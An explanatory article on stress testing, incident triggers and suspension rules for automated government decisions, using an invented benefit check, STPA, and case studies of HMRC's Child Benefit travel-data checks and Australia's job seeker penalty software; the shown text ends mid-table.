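# Analysing the whole workflow of an automated decision: stress tests, incident triggers and rules for suspending a system

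## What a workflow is and how it is analysed

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a transaction that software makes, or largely determines before a person signs it off. Benefit agencies use such decisions to stop payments, banks to refuse loans, hospitals to call a nurse to a bed, and trading firms to send orders to an exchange. The workflow is the whole chain of steps from the incoming data to the effect on the person. Data arrive, a program links them to a person, a rule or a model produces a result, somebody may look at the result, a letter goes out, and the person may appeal. The model is the statistical or machine-learned component that turns data into a score or a prediction. Some automated decisions use only fixed rules and have no model.

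Official definitions differ in how much of the workflow they cover. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), guidance from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about Australia's federal agencies, defines an automated system as any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision process. This includes software that only recommends a decision or only gathers facts by matching data from other sources. British data protection law is narrower. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly serious one. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, uses the term "automated decision-making" only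 for decisions that meet both conditions.

The broad sense is more useful for tracing failures, because a signature is weak evidence of how much thought preceded it. In a draft impact assessment, ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### An invented benefit check

Imagine an agency that pays a monthly housing allowance to people whose income lies below a limit. Every month it checks 100,000 recipients, a different group each time:

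1. Payroll records arrive from the tax office.
2. A program matches the records to recipients by name, date of birth and identity number.
3. A model scores how likely each recipient is to have passed the income limit, and flags everyone above a set score.
4. A caseworker reviews each flag with the payroll record and the person's file on screen.
5. If the caseworker agrees with the flag, the agency stops the person's money for a time. This is a payment suspension.
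6. A letter asks the person for proof of income.
7. The person sends proof or appeals, and the agency either resumes the payment or ends the claim.

Suppose 1% of the 100,000 people, or 1,000, are ineligible. The model correctly flags 90% of them, or 900 people. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 99,000 eligible people, or 1,980. Only 31% of the 2,880 flags are correct, even though the model is fairly good. There are 99 eligible people for every ineligible person, so a small error rate among eligible people produces more flags than a high detection rate among ineligible people.

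Caseworkers then clear 80% of the wrong flags. They also clear 5% of the correct ones by mistake.

| | Ineligible people stopped | Eligible people stopped | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Model, then caseworker review | 855 | 396 | 68% |

The review lets 45 ineligible people keep their money, on top of the 100 whom the model missed, but it spares 1,584 eligible people a payment suspension.

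If step 4 is removed, perhaps because a new manager thinks the model is accurate enough without it, five times as many eligible people lose their money. Re-testing the model will still give 90% and 2%, because the model has not changed. Something similar happened in Britain, where a check used in the pilot of a scheme for policing Child Benefit was missing from the rollout.

A workflow's results can also change when nobody has altered any of its steps. One cause is drift, a change in the incoming data or the population that makes a system behave differently. If people start to report pay rises sooner, and the ineligible share falls from 1% to 0.5%, the same model produces 450 correct flags and 1,990 wrong ones. The share of flags that are correct before review drops to 18%. The law may also change while the software keeps applying the old rule, as happened with penalties for Australian job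 seekers.

### Stressing the same workflow

An ordinary test checks whether a step, or the whole workflow, gives the right result under the conditions its designers expect. A stress test deliberately tries it under worse conditions than usual, such as doubled volume, bad data or missing staff. An agency needs both, as the benefit check shows.

Suppose now that the caseworkers can review only 2,000 cases a month. The model still sends them 2,880, so the backlog grows by 880 a month. After *t* months it is *t* × (flags per month − reviews per month). Dividing the backlog by the number of reviews per month gives the wait, in months, for a newly flagged case. If volume doubles to 5,760 flags a month and the staff stays the same, the backlog grows by 3,760 a month.

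| End of month | Backlog at 2,880 flags | Wait for a new flag | Backlog at 5,760 flags | Wait for a new flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 880 | 0.4 months | 3,760 | 1.9 months |
| 3 | 2,640 | 1.3 months | 11,280 | 5.6 months |
| 6 | 5,280 | 2.6 months | 22,560 | 11.3 months |
| 12 | 10,560 | 5.3 months | 45,120 | 22.6 months |

Twice the volume makes the backlog grow more than four times as fast, because the queue collects only what exceeds capacity.

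A design choice outside the model determines who suffers from the queue. If payments continue until a caseworker has reviewed the case, the agency keeps paying people who no longer qualify. If the agency stops payments as soon as the model flags a case, about 3,630 eligible people are waiting without their allowance after six months.

Suppose someone has tried to keep cases moving by setting the software to treat any flag that no caseworker opens within the month as confirmed. Caseworkers review 2,000 flags, and the other 880 lead directly to suspended payments. If the unopened cases are a typical mix, a total of about 869 ineligible and 880 eligible people have their payments suspended that month, and the share of suspensions that are correct falls from 68% to 50%. At doubled volume it falls to 38%, most of the way to what it would be with no review at all. In the terms of the British statute,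 the agency is also using one piece of software to take two kinds of decision, some with human involvement and some without.

Hiring more reviewers does not fully solve the problem either. With capacity for 3,000 reviews a month, the workflow passes an ordinary test at 2,880 flags a month. If the volume doubles for a single month, 2,760 cases are left over. Once the volume returns to normal, the spare capacity is only 120 reviews a month, so the staff need 23 months to clear the backlog.

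### Noticing, stopping and restarting

An alert is a message, such as a line on the manager's dashboard that turns red when the backlog passes 1,000. People may act on it or get used to it. An incident trigger is a condition, written down in advance, under which someone must investigate, report or stop the system. In a normal month the caseworkers of the benefit check clear about 57% of the flags they see. The agency could rule that if they clear more than 65% in any month, the operations manager must stop new flags by the next working day. The fall in the ineligible share described above would set off this trigger by raising the figure to 66%.

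The same trigger would miss the runaway queue, because caseworkers would still clear 57% of the flags they opened while the harm came from the flags they never opened. A second condition, based on the number of payments suspended without a review, would detect the problem. That condition is hard to think of without looking at the whole workflow.

System suspension means stopping an automated system, or part of it, for a time. It is different from payment suspension, which stops a person's payments, and suspending the system may be what gets people their money back. The agency might stop the whole check, or it might stop only steps 5 and 6 and let the model go on scoring in the background. In both cases it needs a fallback, which sets how decisions are made in the meantime, or whether they are made at all. Here the fallback could be to keep paying everyone while caseworkers check a random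 sample by hand. The agency also needs a restart condition, meaning what somebody must show before the system may run again, such as a backlog under 500 and a clean re-check of last month's matches. Permanent withdrawal has no restart condition, so if an agency switches a system off without writing one down, its staff won't know whether the system has been suspended or withdrawn.

The people who run a system monitor it week by week, using figures they have chosen to collect. In an audit, people who do not run the system examine it against stated criteria. The difference matters most when nobody collects the relevant figures. If no report counts the unreviewed payment suspensions, the monitoring team can miss them for a year, whereas an auditor who follows a sample of decisions from start to finish will come across them in the files.

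### System-theoretic process analysis

The arithmetic above applies only to failures that someone has already thought of. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding failures worth considering. It comes from safety engineering, which studies accidents in aircraft, power stations and similar systems, and is based on a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the procedure.

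Their starting point is that accidents can happen even when no part has failed. In one of their examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars were parked on Washington State ferries, the movement of the ferry triggered the device, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks had removed the cars. Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into parts and estimate how likely each part is to fail. They don't account for this kind of accident, because every device worked as designed.

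Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to the people or systems below it and receives feedback. It acts on its understanding of the situation, which may be wrong. The analysis has four steps.

The analyst first names the losses, which are outcomes that take away something people with a stake in the system value and that they find unacceptable. In the benefit check, an eligible person may go without money for rent, the agency may pay people who do not qualify, and a person may be unable to get a wrong decision corrected. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. One hazard is that the agency withholds money from someone who meets the rules. The agency can control this hazard, but it cannot control outside conditions such as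 whether that person has savings or faces eviction on Friday. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming causes such as "model error" this early, because this narrows the search to causes that everyone already suspects.

The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The agency's director is at the top and sets policy and budget. The operations manager comes next, sets the flagging score and staffing, and can order a system suspension. The model and the caseworkers are below the manager, followed by the payment system and then the payment itself. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. A downward arrow means only that someone can give the command, and the analyst does not assume that anyone obeys it.

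Drawing the diagram sometimes exposes a flaw by itself. In the invented agency, the results of appeals go to the legal department, so the operations manager, who sets the flagging score, never learns which flags were wrong. In *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Joe, Hettinger and colleagues (2023) mapped a generic maintenance organisation for nuclear plants, which is also largely a workflow of people passing information to each other. Just by inspecting the diagram, they found that communication links were missing between units at the same level. The full analysis then produced six system-level constraints and 27 design requirements.

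**The analyst lists the commands that would be unsafe.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst checks every downward arrow for all four. The table shows this for two commands in the benefit check.

| Command | Nobody gives it | Somebody gives it | Wrong time or order | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker: stop this person's payment | Income has passed the limit and money keeps going out | The payroll record belongs to a namesake | The money stops weeks before the letter arrives | The money stays off after the person has sent proof |
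| Operations manager: stop the system | Wrong flags are rising and payment suspensions continue | The check is working and no fallback exists | The order comes after the month's payment run | The system restarts before anyone has repaired the matching program |

Each entry must state the circumstances that make the action unsafe. The check exists to stop payments, and stopping one is unsafe here only because the payroll record belongs to someone else with the same name. Each entry can then be rewritten as a requirement. For example, a caseworker must not stop a payment until the identity number on the payroll record matches the one on file.

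The analyst then **finds how each unsafe command could occur** by asking why a sensible person or a working program would give it. Suppose a caseworker stops an eligible person's payment. The payroll record may be out of date, or the caseworker may have misread a correct one. The procedure may also encourage the error, for instance if agreeing with the model takes one click and disagreeing requires a written justification. The analyst must also look for correct commands that never take effect. For example, a caseworker may clear a flag, but the payment still stops because the overnight file to the payment system fails.

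*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies the four steps to Avola, a tool that caseworkers in one Dutch city use to judge whether people qualify for welfare. Avola encodes the legal rules and contains no learned model. The city stresses in its public register of algorithms that a caseworker has the final say. In one of the paper's scenarios, a citizen's data are out of date and Avola recommends a refusal. The caseworker approves the recommendation because they trust a program that "implements the law".

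Their next scenario is more instructive for designing incident triggers. The refused citizen complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city's own impact assessment recorded that nobody tracked error figures and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If staff handle each complaint separately and never pool them, they won't see a pattern or ask the supplier for a correction, and the tool will keep making the same mistake. The researchers inferred these possible failures from documents, interviews and workshops. They did not observe wrongful refusals and found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment, but the city had no error figures with which to rule the scenario out.

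Such uses are now only a small extension of the method. In March 2025 the engineering body SAE International issued the *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*, whose scope includes organisational processes and systems that consist purely of data, such as Google Maps.

### What the method cannot find

STPA gives no quantities. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' aviation agency, lists this among STPA's limitations, but adds that figures for complex systems of people and machines are often too unreliable to be useful. The gap is serious for the benefit check. An analyst following the four steps would record that the review may come too late, but would not arrive at the 880 cases a month or find that doubling the volume lengthens the wait from five months to nearly two years. Somebody has to calculate those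 figures or run the stress test to get them.

Without quantities, the results are also unranked, and there can be very many of them. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, the analysts had to add a ranking procedure to cope with the volume.

The method also has trouble modelling precisely how staff adapt when the official procedure does not fit the day's work, which ICAO links to the method's engineering roots. For example, caseworkers who have learned that flags from one employer are always wrong may clear them without opening them, but the diagram will still show a review. Part of the workflow may also be outside the analyst's control. If the payroll records belong to the tax office, the analyst can note that they arrive late but cannot redesign how they are made.

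Analysts also cannot be sure that their list of scenarios is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command provably complete, but that claim covers only the columns of the table, and analysts still need imagination to fill in the cells. The two also report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. This is the inventors' own account, and such comparisons don't show how much both methods missed. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, has since proposed a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can spot gaps. Finding every scenario is harder when a system has learned components. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to software that learns by trial and error and adds systematic disturbances of the software's inputs, but its developers concede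 that it may still miss rare cases.

The most basic limit of the analysis is that it can only trace losses that somebody has named in the first step. In the Dutch study, municipal staff added political bodies to the map, campaigners added routes for complaint, and ombudsman staff added the counsellors a citizen might turn to. One of the ombudsman staff remarked that the meeting of citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. None of de Troya and colleagues' eight participants was a welfare claimant. If frightening letters lead some people to stop claiming an allowance they are entitled to, officials may never list that as a loss, and it will be missing from the later steps too.

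## Child Benefit and airline data in Britain: a check removed between pilot and rollout

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, a weekly sum for people who live in the country and are raising a child. About 6.9 million families receive it. In 2025 HMRC used airline passenger records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. It stopped the payments of 23,794 people while it asked them to prove that they still lived in Britain, and more than 14,000 of them were eligible. A pilot the year before had gone well, but HMRC had changed the workflow since. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament.

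### Passenger records and the 2024 pilot

A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. HMRC therefore relies on parents to report that they have emigrated, and some don't. It originally estimated the loss from these cases at £10 million to £30 million a year, out of £270 million lost to all fraud and error in Child Benefit. In 2021 it began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, which collects passenger details from airlines.

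Those details have known gaps. Airlines send them before departure, so a person who cancels a trip at the last minute may appear to have left. Britain has no border-control record of people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its arrival records. The pilot also used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry seemed to have stayed abroad. The Home Office told HMRC that a match could start an enquiry but was not enough by itself to decide where a person lived.

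The departments shared the data under the Digital Economy Act, which requires a pilot first. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC checked these cases before contacting anyone, and dropped 79 on simple grounds, such as the claimant having died or already being under investigation. The main check used Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll system through which employers deduct income tax. Experienced compliance staff dropped a case if payroll records showed that the person had kept working in Britain during or after the apparent absence. This removed 527 people, 12% of the matches, and their payments continued as normal.

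HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, stopped their payments immediately and sent letters asking for evidence. It found 2,245 of them (61%) ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, so it considered the pilot a success. It estimated that the full scheme would prevent £14 of fraud and error for every £1 spent. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually expect at least £3.

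The same result means that 1,411 eligible people, 39% of those whose payments HMRC stopped, went without the money for a time, even though experienced staff had carried out the payroll check. HMRC had expected to stop payments to some eligible people. It described the effect on them as a "small additional administrational burden" and estimated that it would reach less than 1% of Child Benefit recipients. But 1% of 6.9 million families is 69,000, and eligible people made up a much larger share of those whose payments were stopped.

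One aim of the pilot was to learn how claimants experienced the process, but the performance measures the NAO lists, such as losses prevented and the percentage of cases confirmed, all concern fraud. Setting a pilot's aims in advance, as Amsterdam did for its welfare fraud model, helps only if somebody measures each of them.

### Three changes before the rollout

In May 2025 operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided at a workshop to move the payroll check from the start of the enquiry to the end. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs at a hearing in January 2026 that the purpose was to "streamline" the process as it grew (Treasury Committee, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026). HMRC gave the auditors a more specific reason. It had planned to use staff from tax credits, an older benefit that was closing, because they knew compliance work, but they were not available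 in time. HMRC used temporary staff instead. Reading a payroll record takes judgement, since a company pension, a foreign employer or a directorship can make it misleading, and HMRC thought this too complicated for beginners. Money was not the obstacle, since the government had funded 180 extra counter-fraud staff for the expansion, according to a written answer by the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (*Child Benefit*, 2025).

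Moving the check did harm mainly because HMRC stopped payments on the first day of the enquiry. Checking payroll records at the end of an enquiry reveals much the same information as checking them at the start, but by then the person has been without the money for weeks. An analyst using STPA would have had a fair chance of finding this problem under "wrong time or order".

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff opened each enquiry and stopped each payment by hand. But it had judged these staff too inexperienced to read the record most likely to contradict the match. The travel data largely determined what staff did in each case, so these were automated decisions in the broad sense.

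The workshop also changed the letter. Some people who move to another European country keep their right to Child Benefit under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. The pilot's form had 14 questions. The new one had 73 and ran to 14 pages, and HMRC sent it to everyone in the rollout who had travelled to the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality. HMRC believes that these people were the majority of the rollout, but it could not extract the number from its data. It had not tested the form or consulted its own customer service specialists.

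The third change was unintended. The pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout data covered five years. HMRC explained that it noticed only after the rollout had begun because the match rate was about the same as in the pilot. That similarity is a little surprising, since a longer period should catch more people, but it shows that a match rate is a weak test of incoming data. Checking the dates of the absences would have revealed the change immediately. The longer period increased the risk that parents would be questioned about absences from before their child was born.

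Nobody senior approved the two deliberate changes. HMRC's internal auditors reported in December 2025 that no senior official was responsible for the scheme and that there was no forum to approve its move from pilot to routine operation. Staff had made the key decisions without a formal risk assessment. HMRC told the NAO that staff said they had felt empowered to do so.

HMRC did not have to tell anyone outside the department about the changes either. A cross-government board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, oversees data sharing under the Digital Economy Act. The code of practice requires departments to report changes to the board during a pilot, including those that affect who receives a letter or loses payments, but not after it. HMRC presented its results to the board in April 2025, redesigned the process in May, and asked in June to make the data sharing routine. When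 final approval came in July, HMRC had still not mentioned the changes, so the board had approved the expansion on evidence from a process that HMRC no longer intended to use.

HMRC considered the payroll check an internal matter because it came after the data had been shared. The board agrees that detailed oversight of such processes is outside its remit, but it told the auditors that it would expect departments to report major changes. It has since introduced an annual check in which departments must declare such changes.

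### How many people wrongly lost payments

HMRC's public figures for eligible people changed a great deal and were wrong for a while. The table compares the first figures, as Marks gave them to the Treasury Committee, with the revised series in his letter to the committee of 2 September 2026 (Marks, 2026).

| End of month | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, revised | Ineligible, revised | Still open, revised |
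|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 | | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The December figure of 17,048, or 71% of all the cases, appeared in press reports such as Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The figure was about 4,200 too high. HMRC's statisticians later found that staff had counted cases that had gone through an initial risk assessment but never become enquiries, according to a summary of HMRC's March letter in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

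Even an accurate count in December would have been a misleading measure of the scheme, because eligible people want their money back and reply quickly. People who have emigrated often do not reply, and HMRC closes their cases only after the deadlines have passed. The ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% two months later. Marks had warned the committee in January that the final figure would probably be between 30% and 50%.

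The best current figure for eligible people whose payments HMRC stopped is 14,400, from July 2026. In April 2026 the National Audit Office counted 8,829 people whom HMRC had confirmed as eligible through an enquiry and another 5,327 whose payments it had restored after a late payroll check, a total of 14,156 who had lost payments. The figure of "more than 8,000" covers only the first group. The winter count of 13,700 differs from the April total mainly because HMRC had not yet finished.

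It is still not exact. HMRC treats people who never reply as ineligible, and some of them may have missed a letter or given up on a 14-page form. The number it counted as ineligible fell by about 300 between March and July as people asked HMRC to reconsider. HMRC may also have passed some people who did live abroad, because it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents once the problems had emerged.

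To compare the rollout with the pilot, the auditors included people cleared by payroll checks in both sets of figures. On that basis, 54% of the pilot's matches were ineligible, compared with 38% of the rollout's. HMRC's figure of 61% for the pilot excludes people the payroll check had already removed, so comparing it with the 38% exaggerates the fall.

### How much the missing check explains

The obvious estimate applies the pilot's 12% to the 23,794 people in the rollout, which gives about 2,855, or a fifth of the 14,156 in the auditors' count. The auditors exclude cases dropped on other grounds, which raises the pilot's share to about 12.6% and the estimate to about 3,000.

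If the pilot's process had handled all 23,794 cases and produced the same proportions, it would have stopped payments to about 8,030 eligible people, even with the payroll check in place.

| Eligible people whose payments stopped in the rollout | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected under the pilot's process, with the payroll check | 8,030 | 57% |
| Expected because the check was missing | 3,000 | 21% |
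| Remainder | 3,130 | 22% |

On this estimate, more than half of the harm came from HMRC stopping payments before asking any questions, which it did in both the pilot and the rollout. The problem had already appeared in the pilot, but that involved only 1,411 people and caused no scandal.

The missing check may have mattered more than the table suggests. When HMRC later ran a simplified version, it cleared 5,327 people, or 38% of the eligible total. HMRC says this version was less robust than the original and would favour the claimant, which explains part of the difference. The matches may also have been worse. The auditors think a payroll check might have caught some of the errors that the longer look-back made more likely, along with travel records attached to the wrong person. The late check also covered only enquiries that were still open, and HMRC had confirmed about 2,500 people as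 eligible by the end of October. If all of them would also have passed a payroll check, the check could have spared about 7,800 people, or 55%. The true share is therefore between a fifth and a little over half, and the published figures do not narrow it further.

The gap in Northern Ireland's travel data accounts for few of the wrongly stopped payments. Many people there fly from a local airport, return through Dublin and cross the land border, where nobody records them. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 people investigated in Northern Ireland (90%) were eligible. They make up only 5% of all the eligible people whose payments stopped. At the rate found in the rest of the country, about 490 of the 826 would have been eligible, so the gap added roughly 250 people.

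HMRC's explanation for missing this in the pilot is weak. Jonathan Athow, one of its directors general, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few for the problem to show. But if 90% of those people were eligible, that would be 126, compared with about 65 at the pilot's overall rate. A difference that large is easy to see in 140 cases if somebody breaks the results down by region. The gap was also documented before the rollout.

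HMRC had stopped payments before anyone read the longer letter, but the letter made them harder to restore. The looser telephone rule made them easier to restore, and HMRC attributes the lower ineligible share mainly to that rule. If HMRC is right, some of the 3,130 people in the table's last row were ineligible claimants who passed under the looser rule, and the harm to eligible people was smaller than the total implies.

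### The signals of October 2025

HMRC began slowly, with 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August according to the National Audit Office, and sped up from the middle of September.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls per 100 active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 268 | 141 | 8 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 132 | 4 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 403 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13 |
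| 6 October | 4,024 | 1,486 | 12 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16 |
| 3 November | 0 | 2,803 | 19 |

HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the rising total did not at first look alarming. But the number of calls per active enquiry, which adjusts for that growth, jumped at the end of September. HMRC had no targets for claimants' experience and no incident trigger based on calls. It tracked complaints only for all Child Benefit investigations combined, and that total did not rise.

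Claimants noticed the problem first, and they telephoned HMRC, wrote to their MPs and spoke to journalists. HMRC became aware of it in mid-October, as Tomlinson (2026) confirmed to Parliament in *Child Benefit*. In the week beginning 20 October, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries, the most of any week. It stopped opening new ones only at the end of the month, about three months after the start and two weeks after learning of the problem.

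If HMRC had set a rule in advance to halt new cases when calls reached 12 per 100 active enquiries in any week, it would have stopped after the week of 29 September, and about 14,200 of the 23,794 people would have kept their payments for the time being. That threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and ineligible people call too, so a direct test would have been better. An experienced officer checking 100 of the August cases against payroll records would have found about 22 people with jobs in Britain, if those cases resembled the later ones. HMRC had opened almost 2,000 enquiries before it sped up, but the NAO's timeline contains no review at that point.

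HMRC itself decided to stop. It had not named a senior owner for the scheme, so nobody had a specific duty to make that decision, and the data-sharing board had no role in running investigations. HMRC halted new enquiries and the exchange of data with the Home Office. The fallback was to keep paying Child Benefit to the more than 14,000 matched people whose cases it had not started.

Suspending the system did not restore payments to people already under investigation. They went without until HMRC found them on a payroll or they proved their eligibility. HMRC trained the temporary staff to run a simpler payroll check, which suggests it could have given them this check in August. HMRC had finished its enquiries into 76% of the eligible people by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. About 1,000 were still waiting in the new year. It backdated the payments but could not tell the auditors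 the average wait.

### The restart from March 2026

HMRC moved the scheme to its Operational Excellence Directorate, which is responsible for improving customer service. In February 2026 the directorate confirmed that investigations could restart, and the new process began in March. HMRC had restored the payroll check at the start of the process and added ferry and Channel Tunnel data. It also excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and children born after the absence. A claimant now had a month to reply before HMRC stopped any payment, and a further month before it made a decision.

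The month's notice costs HMRC little. HMRC estimated that the rollout would save £60 million from about 9,500 ineligible people, or roughly £6,300 each. Child Benefit for one child is about £117 a month, so paying an ineligible family for one more month gives up about 2% of that saving. HMRC had defended suspending payments immediately partly because most people in the pilot were ineligible. Given these amounts, that argument would have been weak even if nine in ten had been ineligible.

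HMRC called the first phase "hypercare". It opened no more than 50 enquiries a week at first, a separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff telephoned claimants to find out whether they understood the letters. In the second half of April it raised the number to 100 a week. A cap limits the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed yet. In October 2025 two weeks' delay exposed almost 10,000 people to the faulty process, whereas at 50 a week it would have exposed 100. (Australia has staged a restart differently, by legal provision, for its job seeker penalties.)

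HMRC was less clear about what would justify each increase. A new working group, led by a director, was to base its decisions on performance, but the NAO's account gives no target figure for the process. Marks wrote in September that hypercare had succeeded and the scheme was back in routine operation. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July. Caps of 50 and then 100 a week would have allowed fewer than 2,000 by that date, so HMRC must have gone well beyond them.

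Only about 650 of the 4,100 cases (16%) had closed. Almost half of the people in those cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. This is encouraging, and the share may rise, because eligible people tended to finish first last time. But most cases were still open, and HMRC had misread unfinished results before.

### Savings, criticism and the parliamentary inquiry

HMRC argues that the scheme finds money other methods miss. The scheme prevented an estimated £15 million of wrong payments in the pilot and £60 million in the first rollout. HMRC considered asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility from time to time instead, but this would have burdened millions of people rather than thousands. It also points out that it changed the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

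The savings are substantial, but the first year fell well short of the £128 million that HMRC had assumed. HMRC had expected to find 20,475 ineligible people and save about £6,250 on each. The rollout saved almost the same amount per person, so the shortfall came from finding fewer people, partly because HMRC had to stop. The 14:1 return comes from the pilot, and HMRC has yet to add the cost of putting things right. The low compensation bill is poor evidence that little harm occurred, because HMRC paid only people who could show financial loss or distress. Its staff had also handled more than 22,500 calls.

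Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, called the rollout "cavalier" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*). The NAO was milder, encouraging HMRC to keep trying new methods but concluding that it had stopped the payments of more eligible people than it needed to. It recommended that HMRC reassess the risks whenever it cannot get the staff it planned for, and monitor claimants' experience alongside the fraud figures. Marks has accepted all the NAO's recommendations.

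Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, has also opened an inquiry building on the NAO's investigation. The committee invited written evidence until 3 July 2026 and plans to question senior HMRC officials about managing the risks of new anti-fraud methods, according to its *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026). The inquiry's introduction still cites HMRC's January statement that it had restored payments in over 70% of the cases.

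Fraud and error in Child Benefit have not yet fallen. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) records that the estimate for 2025–26 was again £270 million and that the head of the NAO again qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts. Marks expects the scheme to have an effect from 2027–28, but to save less than the £350 million first forecast. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is discussing a longer look-back period with the Home Office. This time it intends to exclude absences that predate the Child Benefit award and to avoid investigating people twice for the same absence.

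## Job seeker penalties in Australia: a system that kept running after the law changed

The harm in Australia came from failing to update a workflow, rather than from altering one as HMRC did. In April 2022 Parliament changed the law on penalties for job seekers, but staff and software kept applying the old version for almost 27 months and unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. Lawyers had questioned these cancellations almost ten months before anyone stopped them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) covers the legal error and the slow response to it.

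### How a missed appointment becomes a cancelled payment

Unemployed people in Australia must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments in return for income support. These tasks are called mutual obligations, and since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for missing them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy and runs the software. Its head, the Secretary, holds the legal powers and can order staff to stop using them. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on the heavier penalties. Contractors called employment services providers set most people's tasks and report who has missed them. In late 2024 the framework covered about 641,000 people a month, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), part of a review the consultancy did for the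 government.

The Ombudsman and DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) describe the steps:

1. A person misses a task. They have five business days, called the resolution time, to give a valid reason or catch up. After that their payment goes on hold. This payment suspension ends, with the money paid in full, when the person "reconnects", for example by doing what they had missed.
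2. If there was no valid reason, the person receives a demerit and moves from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone.
3. After three demerits in six months, the provider interviews the person to check whether the tasks suit them. After two more, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If either finds the tasks unsuitable, the person returns to the Green Zone with no demerits.
4. Otherwise the person enters the Penalty Zone. A Services Australia officer now investigates each missed task and decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse, such as illness or domestic violence.
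5. Without an excuse, the first missed task in this zone costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third leads to cancellation. The person gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again.

In most cases, a person loses the payment on the eighth missed task. The officer's last step was to decide whether the person had an excuse. If the officer recorded a failure without an excuse, the software cancelled the payment immediately, and nobody separately decided to cancel it.

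These sums matter much more to the recipient than to the government. JobSeeker Payment, the main unemployment benefit, was between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight in 2025, with limited exceptions. One estimate of the poverty line for a single adult was A$978. A cancellation therefore cost the recipient, who was unlikely to have savings, at least A$1,430.

### From "must" to "may"

Until 8 April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act made the last step mandatory. If a person had persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse, the Secretary "must" reduce or cancel the payment. An amending act that took effect that day replaced "must" with "may". An officer who rejected the excuse now also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response for that person.

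The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. The person may have no good excuse for missing the appointment, but cancelling a month's income would be out of proportion.

| Reasonable excuse? | Is cancellation the right response? | Result under the law since April 2022 | Result from the software |
|---|---|---|---|
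| Yes | Question does not arise | Payment continues | Payment continues |
| No | Yes | Payment ends | Payment ends |
| No | No | Payment continues | Payment ends |

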